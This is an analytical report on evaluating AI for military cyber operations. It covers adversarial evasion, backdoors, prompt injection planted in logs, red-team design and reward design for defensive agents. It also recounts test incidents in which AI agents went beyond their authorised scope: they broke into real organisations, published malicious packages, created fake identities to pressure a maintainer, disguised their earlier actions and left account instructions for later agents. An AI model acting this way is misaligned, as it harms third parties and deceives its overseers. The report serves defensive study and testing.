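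Researchers have tried to automate attribution. In *DeepAPT* (2017), Rosenberg, Sicard and David trained a neural network on records of what malware did when run in isolation. It classified 1,000 test files as Chinese or Russian with 94.6% accuracy. Because governments rarely admit to writing malware, the labels came from earlier human attributions. The network also had no category for other countries, so it would have assigned a North Korean sample to China or Russia. To ease the shortage of labels, Gray, Sgandurra and Cavallaro published a list of 15,660 samples and 164 groups in *Identifying Authorship Style in Malicious Binaries* (2021), but these labels also depend on analysts' conclusions.

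That makes the accuracy figures hard to interpret. If analysts grouped malware by similarities in the code and a model learns the same similarities, a high score shows that it can imitate the analysts. It doesn't show that they were right. A better test would

- use only cases with independent proof, such as seized computers or a confession,
- keep whole campaigns out of the training data,
- allow the answer "unknown", and
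- copy telltale marks from one group's malware into another's and count how often the answer changes.

There would be few such cases, so the resulting error rates would be very uncertain. They would still be more useful than a precise measurement of agreement with people who might have been fooled.

Attribution errors become much more dangerous if software acts on them. In 2014 Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor, described a programme called MonsterMind to James Bamford of Wired. By his account, it would recognise and block incoming attacks and could strike back automatically. Snowden objected that attackers often route their traffic through other countries, so someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and the response might hit a Russian hospital. The public evidence for the programme is essentially his account, so outsiders can't tell whether it was ever able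 to strike back.

A program that counter-attacks automatically could wait until the other machine completes a two-way connection. An attacker then couldn't misdirect it just by forging the return address on his packets, because the replies would go to the address's real owner. This check doesn't help against a hijacked relay, which really is sending the traffic. Once attackers know that the response is automatic, they can use it to attack a third party. A measured attribution accuracy of 95% would then be a poor guide to whether the next counter-attack will hit the right target, because it was measured on attackers who had no reason to provoke one.

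### Legal status as a training label

The usual objection to training a model to recognise military objectives, even with enough past decisions to learn from, is that legal status depends on the circumstances at the time and isn't a property of the target itself. Suppose two identical routers carry identical military traffic. Disabling one tonight would cut off an air-defence battery just before a raid, while the other serves a battery that no planned operation will go near. Perhaps only disabling the first would offer a definite military advantage, and that may change by next week, when the raid is over.

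Developers could add the operation's plan and the expected civilian harm to the model's inputs. This is a reasonable proposal, because lawyers also work from a file of facts and their decisions aren't random. However, the expected military advantage is itself somebody's judgement, and the labels would be past approvals, so the model would learn what lawyers in one force tended to approve, including their mistakes. Lawyers from two allied countries might also label the same case differently because each follows their own government's reading of the law.

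A targeting decision can be correct in the sense that it was lawful or in the sense that the target was identified correctly. A commander who makes every feasible check and reasonably concludes that a building is a headquarters may act lawfully even if it turns out to be a clinic. A commander who attacks without checking has broken the rules even if the building really is a headquarters. If developers label training cases by lawfulness, the model learns to treat the attack on the clinic as correct. If they label cases by outcome, it learns that checking doesn't matter.

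Just Security worried that analysts who rely on a model of associations, as in SKYNET, may gradually start to treat membership of a suspect network as enough to make someone a lawful target, though it isn't. Peace Science Digest's *Artificial Intelligence in U.S. Counterterrorism and the Inescapable Fog of (Endless) War*, which summarises work by Lucy Suchman, argues more broadly that automation compounds existing problems with the criteria for who counts as a threat. A test that uses those criteria as ground truth can't detect such problems.

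*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) shows how awkward it is to quantify the legal assessment. It simulates planning for a hypothetical cyber operation that disables air-defence servers in a coastal city for an hour. Military and civilian services there share infrastructure, so the operation could also cut hospital data links and affect shipping control. The equations track quantities such as the operator's expertise, the operator's trust in the software and the software's authority. The balance starts slightly positive, but when trust collapses, the software loses its authority and the calculated military advantage turns negative. The real advantage of disabling air defences doesn't depend on how much an officer trusts the software. Because the simulation used illustrative values and no operational data, it demonstrates how a human-AI team might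 behave but can't validate a proportionality score.

### Leaving the judgement to a person

Under a more modest proposal, the model establishes facts and a person judges legal status. The model might report that a server runs a certain program, exchanges messages with three radar sites and shares a power supply with a clinic. Testers can check each statement, and a lawyer can decide what follows from them.

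This division works well when there is time. Symantec estimated that Stuxnet's full development cycle may have taken six months, which is long enough for a legal assessment. Recent operations have been much faster. Buzatu cites reports that AI-assisted systems helped to identify and prioritise about 1,000 targets in 24 hours during American operations in Iran in 2026. Those were targets for physical strikes, and identifying a target doesn't mean approving it. Still, if a proper assessment takes half an hour, 1,000 assessments would take 500 hours, or 63 people each working an eight-hour shift. Ten people working the same shift would have less than five minutes per target.

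An agent moving through an adversary's network may need a decision within seconds on whether a machine is a lawful target. Lawyers could approve conditions beforehand, such as "any machine that controls these radars, until midnight", and the agent could check whether they hold. The lawyers would still judge legal status, but only for the circumstances they imagined. To measure how often this goes wrong, testers can use exercise records to show the lawyers the facts when the agent acted, then count how often they would have withdrawn their approval.

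A model's summary can also mix facts with judgement. "Command server" sounds like a fact but already suggests a legal conclusion, and a summary that omits a clinic's use of the same server may determine the outcome before a lawyer sees the case. Testers could give reviewers cases in which the summary omits something important from the underlying records, allowing half an hour for some cases and five minutes for others. If reviewers find most of the omissions in half an hour but few in five minutes, the accreditation should cap the number of targets per reviewer.

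## Testing against deliberate deception

A detector that flagged 90% of the attacks in its test would do about as well on a real network if intruders picked their attacks at random from a similar collection. But an intruder who has a copy of the detector can test an attack against it offline and keep changing the attack until the detector misses it. If each version had an independent 10% chance of getting through, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one of 22 versions would succeed. The intruder can then use that version wherever the detector is in service, and its detection rate against him will be close to zero.

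The average is still useful because most intruders probably don't go to this trouble. But foreign intelligence services might, and armed forces worry about them most.

Target identification is at least as exposed to deception as threat detection, because most of its inputs come from machines that the adversary owns. The adversary can make a command server look like a clinic's so that nobody attacks it, or make a clinic's server look like a command server to provoke an unlawful attack. Testers can have a team disguise machines on a cyber range in both ways. They should count the two errors separately, since the first loses an opportunity to attack and the second may harm patients. The adversary gets less practice than an intruder does, because he usually learns how the model classified a machine only when somebody attacks.

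### Ways to deceive a model

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. Poisoning means corrupting the data from which a model learns. Poisoning can plant a backdoor, which makes the model give the answer the attacker chose whenever an input contains a hidden trigger. The model otherwise works normally. Model extraction means using a model's answers to build a copy that an intruder can practise on.

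Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which they follow instructions that an adversary has planted in the data they read. In cyber defence, adversaries can plant these instructions with little effort. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that intruders write part of the logs themselves, because servers record such things as attempted usernames and requested web addresses.

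### Designing a red-team test

Before attacking a model, a red team needs a threat model, which is a written statement of what the imagined attacker knows, what they may change and how often they may try.

In a white-box test the team knows the model's internals, and in a black-box test it sees only the model's outputs. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds a gray-box level between these two, and also a "hidden-box" level, at which the team presumably can't query the system at all. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, describes attacks that need unimpeded access to a model as unlikely to be practical against well-protected systems, but warns that an attack developed on an accessible model may work on a protected one. A commercial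 detector is easier to protect on a military network than in the offices of the vendor's other customers, so it seems sensible to test with both full and limited access and report both results.

The changes a test permits should match what the attacker controls. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, the attacker could alter 42 of 82 features, such as the size and timing of their own packets, but none that describe only the server's replies. The altered attack must also still work. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) cites a framework explaining that tests on feature values systematically overestimate the attacker's success because changing a real attack to shift one feature also shifts others that the attacker wanted to leave alone. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025) compares altered signals with the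 originals to check whether attacks on a vehicle's internal network still work. For a computer network, testers can run the altered attack on a cyber range and see whether it still achieves its purpose.

The query budget is the number of times the attacker may consult the detector. An intruder who can make ten attempts is very different from one who can make ten thousand, especially if each attempt on a live network may alert an analyst. It also matters whether the attacker sees the detector's score, only whether it raised an alarm, or nothing. DARPA sets no limit on computing power in its tests but measures how much the red team uses, which helps a commander judge who would have the computing power for the same attack.

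Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of altered attacks that the system classifies as harmless. They also need to report the share of attacks the system missed before alteration, because a success rate of 40% is less alarming if the detector already missed 35%. They need the false-alarm rate as well, since a model that flagged everything would otherwise look perfectly robust. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) therefore mixes 15,000 altered attack sessions with 15,000 unaltered harmless ones.

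### One detector and several scores

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* includes a small neural network that detected 99.9% of unaltered attacks. The experiment then altered the attacks under several threat models. The smaller limit on changes lets a typical feature grow by a factor of about 1.9, and the larger one by a factor of about 5. These are the detection rates:

| What the attacker has | Smaller changes | Larger changes |
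|---|---|---|
| Random changes only | 99.9% | 96.7% |
| A substitute model to practise on | 99.7% | 75.8% |
| Full knowledge of the detector | 97.0% | 22.0% |
| Repeated access to the detector's score | 90.9% | 18.7% |

A vendor could accurately report that the detector catches 99.7% of attacks, and a critic could accurately report 18.7% for the same detector. The lower figure comes from what the paper calls a stress test, which allows changes too large for a realistic attacker. Under the smaller limit, detection falls only from 99.7% to 90.9% when the attacker can consult the detector's score instead of a substitute, but the share of missed attacks rises thirtyfold, from 0.3% to 9.1%.

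The attacker with full knowledge did worse than the one who only saw scores, even though someone with full knowledge could also use the scores. The 22.0% therefore can't be the worst result for that threat model, and a better method of attack might lower it further. The result also depends on chance in training. The researcher trained the network five times on different samples, and under the larger limit, detection against the score-based attack ranged from 7.1% to 31.5%. Testers therefore have to attack the version that will enter service, since one trained on a different sample may be much weaker or stronger.

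Another detector in the same experiment, a random forest, still caught 99.8% of attacks under the conditions that reduced the neural network to 18.7%. The paper's suggested explanation, which was not tested, is that the forest relies on features the attacker wasn't allowed to change. If so, the forest may not be robust against an intruder who has taken over a server and controls both ends of the session.

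Most of the altered sessions were also internally inconsistent. In some, for example, the bytes per second no longer matched the total bytes and the duration. When the researcher enforced consistency, detection rose only from 18.7% to 20.7%, so the inconsistencies don't explain the attack's success. Even then, nobody had shown that real packets could produce each altered session.

### Attack success before and after defences

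*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) tested eight kinds of attack against fifteen detectors. One defence, which combined several detectors and trained them on altered attacks as well as ordinary ones, reduced the average success rate of evasion attacks from 41% to 3%. However, the altered attacks came from a single substitute model, and the attacker never adapted them to the defended system. The 3% is therefore the success rate of an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

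*Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (2026) reports a much smaller gain for detectors in networks of connected devices. Against attackers who practised on four different substitutes, the average detection rate was between 49% and 64%, depending on the detector, and a defence raised it to between 60% and 70%. In one pairing of detector and substitute, the defence lowered detection from 50% to 39%, so an intruder who could identify that pairing would have a better chance of evading the defended system than the undefended one.

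Few studies test against an attacker who has studied the defence, although a determined adversary surely would study it. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) reports that an attacker who targeted its decision threshold could plausibly do more damage than any attack it tested. Defences can also make a system perform worse on ordinary traffic. The National Academies found that performance often falls as robustness rises, so testers have to measure the false-alarm rate again after adding a defence.

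Pandey and Bhujang tested language-model assistants by planting instructions in synthetic log entries that recorded attacks. They asked a model to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response, and counted how often the planted text made it play down the attack. They tried four kinds of text and four setups, ranging from no protection to a tightly restricted answer format. The planted text's average success rate fell from 26.6% without protection to 11.8% with restricted answers.

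An attacker wouldn't use an average mixture, though. Two of the four kinds of text never succeeded in the labelling task, and they pull the average down. The most successful kind for each setup gives a different picture of the defences:

| Setup | Average over all tasks | Most successful text, labelling | Most successful text, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 26.6% | 68% | 96% |
| Log fields marked as untrusted | 17.3% | 17% | 75% |
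| Marked and filtered | 13.2% | 22% | 35% |
| Marked, with restricted answers | 11.8% | 33% | 38% |

Restricting the answers looks best on average, but for labelling, the attacker succeeded about half as often with marked fields as with restricted answers. The rates have margins of error of roughly 7 to 9 percentage points, so this difference is probably real, but the one between 35% and 38% may not be.

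In the unprotected summaries, the most successful text usually made the model leave the attack out, play it down or conclude that nobody needed to act. It almost never made the model call an attack harmless outright, so a tester who searched the summaries for the word "harmless" would have missed nearly all of these cases.

Pandey and Bhujang tested only one model, GPT-4o mini, which was small, older and unable to take any action. Newer models may resist these particular texts, and attackers will write others. Old results are a poor guide to how a model will behave. A simulation based on earlier research predicted that one kind of text would succeed 92% of the time in the labelling task without protection, but in that task it never worked on the real model. The Army's GuardianGPT presumably reads similar data, so it needs its own test.

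### GARD and SABER

These are all civilian studies. The Pentagon's main research effort on the same problem was Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), which aimed to replace defences that worked only against particular attacks with ones that worked against broad categories. According to DARPA's *GARD*, the programme produced a testbed called Armory, a toolbox for attacking and defending models, a set of images for testing object detectors, and a collection of typical defences for evaluators to practise on, all for public use. The toolbox covers evasion, poisoning, extraction and attempts to infer what data a model was trained on, according to DARPA (2021).

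It is less clear whether the defences worked. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Matt Turek, a deputy office director at DARPA, said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had given some of its tools to the Pentagon's chief AI office. DARPA requested $10 million for the programme in fiscal 2024 and nothing in fiscal 2025, because the work was ending. GARD's programme page lists no attack success rates from before or after the defences were added. Turek's examples concerned images, such as a sticker that makes a model mistake a tank for a school bus, and a defence against stickers may do little for network traffic. The lasting result is probably the testing tools, which could help with the counter-AI tests that Pentagon manuals require.

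Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) is building a red team to attack military systems under realistic conditions. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), most earlier demonstrations of such attacks took place in laboratories where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. Battlefield AI systems might be deployed within one to three years, but DARPA's *SABER* says that their operational security risks "remain largely unknown".

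The programme is still under way. HigherGov (2026), a site that tracks government contracts, lists an award of up to $3.9 million that runs from February 2026 to January 2028, and Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million award in May. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, programme manager Nathaniel Bastian described a schedule of four months of planning, nine months of exercises against unmanned ground vehicles, a similar stage with drones, and a final review. If the schedule began with the February contract, the ground-vehicle stage should end around March 2027.

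SABER will provide little direct evidence about cyber tools. It covers vehicles and drones, leaves out language models, and looks for weaknesses without developing defences, although the red team will share what it finds. DARPA must also approve any publication, so outsiders may never see the success rates. But Cyber Command and the NSA are partners, and Bastian's main argument also applies to their systems. He says testers have focused too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and development process around it. Panoptic Junction, for example, reads authorisation files to decide where to look. An intruder who could alter those files might steer the search away from himself without deceiving the classifier.

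### Looking for a backdoor

Brian Hermann, who runs cyber acquisition at the Defense Information Systems Agency, named poisoning as an obstacle to accrediting AI that makes its own defensive decisions, according to MeriTalk. He said the Pentagon must be confident that adversaries haven't hijacked the system.

Testing alone can't provide much confidence that a model has no backdoor, because a model with a backdoor behaves normally on every input without the trigger. This differs from a model that recognises a test and behaves better during it. Suppose the trigger is one particular eight-byte value in a packet. A tester who tried a million values a second would need more than 580,000 years to try all 2⁶⁴, and would first have to guess that the trigger had this form. The National Academies call testing every possible trigger intractable.

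Researchers have cleverer search methods, but a clean result is still hard to interpret. Suppose an official thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor, and the search finds 30% of the backdoors that testers plant for practice. If it finds nothing, the chance falls only to 0.7%. A method that found 95% would lower it to about 0.05%, but the 95% applies only to backdoors like the ones the testers planted. An adversary can run the same search on the model before delivering it and keep only a backdoor that the search misses.

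Armed forces already accept the risk that hostile programmers have hidden backdoors in ordinary software, but reviewers can at least read source code, which they can't do with learned parameters. Searching a model for backdoors is still worthwhile because it catches careless work and makes the adversary's job harder, but the results should count for little in an accreditation.

The National Academies suggest using a simulated backdoor to make a model fail and checking whether a separate monitor detects the failure. This is a good way to test the monitor, but the test works best for backdoors that degrade performance broadly, because a backdoor that lets one session pass each year would leave every daily statistic unchanged.

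### Evidence from the way a model was made

Better evidence has to come from the model's history. Provenance records show where each piece of training data came from, who changed it, and which data and code produced which version of the model. They can't show that the data is clean, since an accurate record of poisoned data looks like any other record. The records become valuable when someone discovers that a supplier was compromised, because the owners can then find every model trained on that supplier's data and retrain it without that data.

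Controlling the training pipeline means limiting who can change the data, labels and code, and having a second person approve each change. An independent team can also repeat the training from the records and compare the result with the delivered model. The National Academies want training data to have the same access protection as the models themselves, partly because an adversary who only reads the data learns how to deceive the model. But a detector has to learn from recent traffic to keep up with drift, and intruders produce some of that traffic, so its owners can't keep adversaries out of the training data completely.

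The third safeguard is to compare models trained by different teams on different data. The simplest way is to run two detectors and raise an alarm when either one does. An attack that uses a backdoor in one then goes undetected only if the other also misses it. On the example network this could double the false alarms to about 20,000 a day, so a force might reserve it for its most important servers. The models also need to be independent, because one backdoor could be in both if the teams used the same public dataset or started from the same existing model. Even without a backdoor, an evasion attack that fools one detector may fool the other.

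A buyer of a commercial model can obtain only some of this. A vendor might provide a summary of its data sources and a signed statement about its security, but full records would expose trade secrets. For a language model trained on a large part of the web, even full records wouldn't let anyone vouch for every page. The Pentagon may have enough bargaining power to inspect a vendor's pipeline, but a small command buying a finished product probably doesn't. Either can control any further training it does itself, but this doesn't reveal what was already in the model.

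Buyers can compare models without a vendor's help, and Cyber Command's infrastructure for switching between models should make that easier. Establishing that the models are independent is harder because it requires some of the development history that vendors prefer not to disclose. A buyer can still ask each vendor in writing which existing model and public datasets it started from, and treat two products as one if they were built on the same model.

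## Testing agents that act on networks

Agents are harder to test than classifiers because each action changes what they see next. If an agent disconnects the wrong server, the intruder carries on elsewhere, that server's logs stop arriving, and users report an outage. A tester therefore can't specify the correct action for every step in advance. With only ten possible actions at each step, a run of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences, and at many points more than one action is reasonable.

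Testers have to score whole runs. A run starts from a network in a known state, with an intruder to stop or an order to carry out, and ends when the agent finishes or time runs out.

Scores on separate tasks are a poor substitute for tests of a whole operation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, runs both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% on AISI's expert-level single tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It completed The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step intrusion into a company's network, in only 2 of 10 attempts. Newer models are stronger, but their failures also compound over many steps. An agent with a 95% chance of success at each of 32 steps, and no retries, would finish 19% of the time. The risk that an agent acts outside its scope also grows with the length of a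 run. If it does so once in 1,000 actions on average, and the errors are independent, a run of 1,900 actions has an 85% chance of including at least one.

### What to count

For a defensive agent, such as those the Army wants from Project Griffin, testers need at least these measures:

- the share of intrusions contained, meaning that the agent stopped the intruder before he reached the systems he was after,
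- the service that users lost, and how much of that loss the agent caused itself,
- the number of actions outside the agent's scope, and the share of runs with at least one, and
- recovery time, from the first disruption until users have their service back.

Testers should measure both how many intrusions an agent contains and how much it disrupts legitimate use of the network, because an agent that disconnects every machine in the first second would contain every intrusion. They should also run the same attacks with no agent, because some intrusions fail by themselves.

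Tests of an offensive agent should measure the share of runs in which it reaches its objective and the disruption it causes, above all to systems outside the target list. Testers shouldn't combine these measures with speed in a single score, because a fast agent could then offset the penalty for attacking a clinic.

Averages also hide rare disasters. Suppose users lose ten minutes of service in each of 100 runs with agent A, while with agent B they lose nothing in 99 runs and 15 hours in the other. B has the better average, nine minutes against ten. But the average of the worst five runs is ten minutes for A and three hours for B, so most commanders would probably prefer A. The worst single run and the number of runs are also worth reporting, since a test with more runs will usually include a worse one.

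Good evidence about rare failures takes many runs. By the rule of three, if an agent stays within its scope in all of 300 independent runs, testers can be 95% confident that it leaves its scope in at most about 1% of runs. If each run takes 20 hours, which is realistic for a hard task, a force with 100 copies of its test network needs two and a half days to finish them. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 runs, or 25 days.

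The time and computing power that testers allow also affect the result. AISI found that raising the usual caps on computing power changed agents' measured capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a success proves an agent can do at least that much, but it is unclear how far the ability extends to other contexts. A failure proves less, because an agent that never broke out of its test network in two-hour runs might do so on the second day of a longer run.

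### Simulators and cyber ranges

An untrained agent can't practise on a working network, so researchers train defensive agents in simulators. They mostly use reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each step, and learns to choose the actions that lead to a higher total reward. Training can take millions of steps. Much of the research uses the CAGE challenges, a series of public contests built on a simulator called CybORG.

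The second challenge, CAGE 2, has 13 hosts in three subnets with firewalls between them. The attacker starts on an ordinary user's machine and has to get through the enterprise servers to reach an operational server. The defending agent receives 52 bits, four per host, and chooses among 145 actions, such as analysing a host, restoring it or setting up a decoy. Yawning Titan, another popular simulator, is more abstract. Its network consists of connected nodes, each either compromised or not.

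These simulators are fast enough for thousands of runs, but they leave out most of what makes defence hard. The attacker can act only on its turn, and four bits per host can't represent the ambiguous log entries that analysts work from. Networks of 13 hosts, or even 50 nodes, also have little in common with a military network.

A cyber range is much closer to reality because it runs actual operating systems and software, so an exploit has to work and a restored server takes minutes to restart. This also makes runs slower and more expensive, so testers can do fewer of them. A range still lacks the real people whose work an agent might interrupt and the accumulated oddities of an old network, much as DARPA's artificial traffic lacked the garbage found on a real network. Testers usually don't connect the range to the rest of the internet either.

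### What a reward teaches

Simulator designers usually give the agent points at every step and penalise it for each compromised machine and each costly action. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) tests whether this is a good idea. All three researchers work at the Alan Turing Institute, which is civilian. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), a military research agency, funded the work.

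They compared such "dense" rewards with "sparse" ones, which the agent receives only in a few situations. In Yawning Titan, the designs were:

- sparse positive: +1 when no node is compromised,
- sparse negative: −1 when every node is compromised,
- sparse positive-negative: both of these,
- dense negative: −1 for each compromised node, and
- complex dense: the same, plus penalties for actions.

Agents with different reward functions can't be compared by their rewards, so Bates and colleagues needed a separate measure. They also noticed that the usual scoring can miss compromises, because the simulator calculates the reward at the end of each step, after both the attacker and the defender have acted. If the attacker takes over a node and the defender restores it within the same step, the usual score records no compromise, although on a real network the attacker might have copied a password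 in the meantime. For their "ground truth score", they count the compromised nodes in the middle of the step and again at the end, and use the higher number.

The researchers trained each kind of agent 25 times from scratch and tested every trained agent in 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. The Yawning Titan networks had 2 to 50 nodes, and their simulated attacker acted in 90% of steps, with attacks that never failed. The table gives the average number of compromised machines per step, both across all episodes and for the worst 5%. Lower numbers are better. The Yawning Titan figures are for agents that could also place decoys.

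| Reward design | Yawning Titan, average | Yawning Titan, worst 5% | CAGE 2, average | CAGE 2, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 2.87 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 10.90 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Dense negative | 6.29 | 6.60 | not tested | not tested |
| Complex dense (in CAGE 2, the standard reward) | 6.21 | 6.52 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

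In Yawning Titan, the two designs that reward a clean network clearly outperform the others. The sparse negative design fails because a competent agent rarely loses the whole network and so soon stops receiving any signal to learn from.

The CAGE 2 results of Bates and colleagues only weakly support their conclusion that sparse rewards also produce lower-risk agents. The sparse positive agents were slightly better than the standard ones on average but clearly worse in the worst 5% of episodes. They also let the attacker disrupt the operational server 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03 for the standard agents. But the attacker gained administrator rights on operational hosts only 0.33 times per episode instead of 8.12, and on enterprise hosts 1.31 times instead of 21.80. Bates and colleagues consider the sparse positive policy better because most of the remaining damage is on user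 machines. A commander whose operational server supports air defence might disagree, which is a good reason to report each kind of harm separately.

The order of turns greatly affected the scores. On the 50-node network, all 25 sparse positive-negative agents achieved the theoretical best score of 0.90 when the attacker always moved first. When the order was random, so that the attacker could sometimes act twice in a row, their average score rose to 18.04, more than a third of the network. Agents trained the same way then ranged from very good to very poor, with the best scoring 0.94.

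The score is calculated from a complete record of which nodes are compromised. The simulator provides this record, but defenders of real networks don't have one. Testers on a range can come close because they control the attacker. Bates and colleagues also note that sparse rewards work partly because every episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network. That condition doesn't hold when a force installs an agent on a network where an intruder has already been for a year.

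### From a simulator to a live network

Bates and colleagues leave it to future work to determine whether such results hold outside a simulator. A tester could measure how much the results change by running the same agent against the same attacks in the simulator, on a cyber range, and then on the live network, where the agent's actions would be recorded but not carried out.

The last stage is silent running, in which the system makes decisions but they are not carried out. This is nearly a full test of a classifier, whose outputs don't affect the traffic, but it tests only the first decision of an agent. If the agent decides to isolate a server, the server stays connected, so the data the agent receives afterwards doesn't reflect its decision. Testers can reset the agent and test another first decision, but to test how it responds to the effects of its own actions they have to let it act,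 preferably on a part of the network that matters little.

### Agents that left the test

Testers sometimes give a range internet access because a human attacker would have it. AISI did this in July 2026, when it compared two ranges by running seven models on them a total of 122 times. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity in the models' public versions.

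The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

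The actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, or 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5% to 14.4%. The rate varied widely between models. Mythos 5 took them in nine of its 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. The interval is too narrow because the runs weren't independent. One agent left messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A force that runs many copies of a test at once has to isolate them from each other as well as from the outside.

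OpenAI (2026) said that the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but didn't tell the agents how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. That makes the behaviour easier to understand, but AISI also saw it in runs with correct instructions.

The incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July began with a different mistake. The company and its testing partner, Irregular, misunderstood each other about the set-up, so agents meant to be on a closed network could reach the internet. The prompts said there was no internet access and set no limits on where to look for the hidden information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its models broke into the systems of three organisations. In a later reassessment,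 Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January. OpenAI described a similar case at Irregular involving one of its own models.

| Test | Instructions | The agent's error | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Scope stated, but no rules for using the internet | Went beyond its limits | General security monitoring noticed unusual traffic on the fourth day |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Wrongly told it was contained | Attacked a real company with the fictional target's name, even after recognising that it was real | Review of 141,006 old runs |
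| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Wrongly told it was contained | Explained away evidence that the internet was real and published malicious software | Same review |
| Anthropic, internal research model | Wrongly told it was contained | Took the internet for a replica and broke into a company, then stopped when it realised | Same review |
| Anthropic, early version of Opus 4.6 | Wrongly told it was contained | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Second review, after the first had missed it |
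| OpenAI model at Irregular | Wrongly told it was contained | Mistook a real website for the fictional target | Irregular reported it to OpenAI |

Monitoring did not stop the agent during any of these tests. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The two victims that Anthropic could reach by the time of its own disclosure had not noticed anything. A tester who counts only the out-of-scope actions that someone happens to notice will underestimate how often they occur.

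### Misled or reckless?

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had reason to think everything was simulated. This was a fair first reading, since a commander who tells a soldier that a village is a training site bears most of the blame for what follows.

The later reassessment withdrew that reading, mainly because of Mythos 5. In a run of 1,881 actions, it tried and failed to find money for a phone number, used a free email service instead, and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems, one of which leaked passwords that the agent then used. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the run, without its context, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run itself, the agent clearly interpreted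 the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic then restarted runs from a chosen point with one thing changed, a technique that suits agents well. Just before the agent committed to the malicious package, stronger evidence of a real network raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit message that the host was live on the public internet stopped the agent from uploading the package by the original route, and in 22% of those runs it still looked for a simulated way to do it.

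Reminding the agent of the scope became less effective with each step it took afterward. The agent stopped at once 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% with one step in between, 45% with two, and 40% with three. It never stopped without a reminder. Stating the scope only in the orders at the start of a long operation is therefore weak protection, and testers should measure compliance late in a run as well as early.

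Anthropic acknowledges that these experiments have weaknesses. The restarted runs carried over the earlier bad behaviour, another Claude model simulated the network's replies in the longer runs, and language models did most of the grading. Anthropic was also investigating its own product, though it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Still, comparing versions of the same run provides much better evidence than the agent's own account of what it believed, which the July reading relied on.

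### Two tests that disagree

AISI later built a test in which agents could attack the suppliers of open-source software without affecting anyone outside the test. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, made unsanctioned attacks more often than the company's earlier models. The agents exceeded their limits in this test too, but the testers were looking for it and could count every case.

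The two models ranked in the opposite order in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI reported that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the software security vendor Socket. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI calls the newer model stronger at staying within its authorised scope. Socket points out that the card also describes independent tests in which Astra attempted simulated attacks on open-source maintainers and created fake identities.

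Both results may well be correct, since the tests used different tasks and a model can respect a boundary in one situation and ignore it in another. But a command choosing between the two models would pick Astra after one test and Sol after the other. A figure of 0% also means little without the number of runs, since 0 in 30 runs is consistent with a true rate of nearly 10%.

Testers can reduce this problem by writing many varied scenarios, including tasks that the agent can't complete within its scope and should abandon. Anthropic admitted that before the incidents it had never tested a cyber exercise that had both mixed signs of whether the environment was real and no permitted solution. This combination would be ordinary in an operation, for example when the listed server is offline and a similar one outside the list is easy to reach.

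### What carries over to military agents

All of these were civilian tests of commercial models, reported by the testers and developers. The rates don't transfer to any military system. The agents were playing capture-the-flag, a game that rewards breaking in by any route. A defensive agent whose tools can only isolate machines on its own network can go wrong in far fewer ways.

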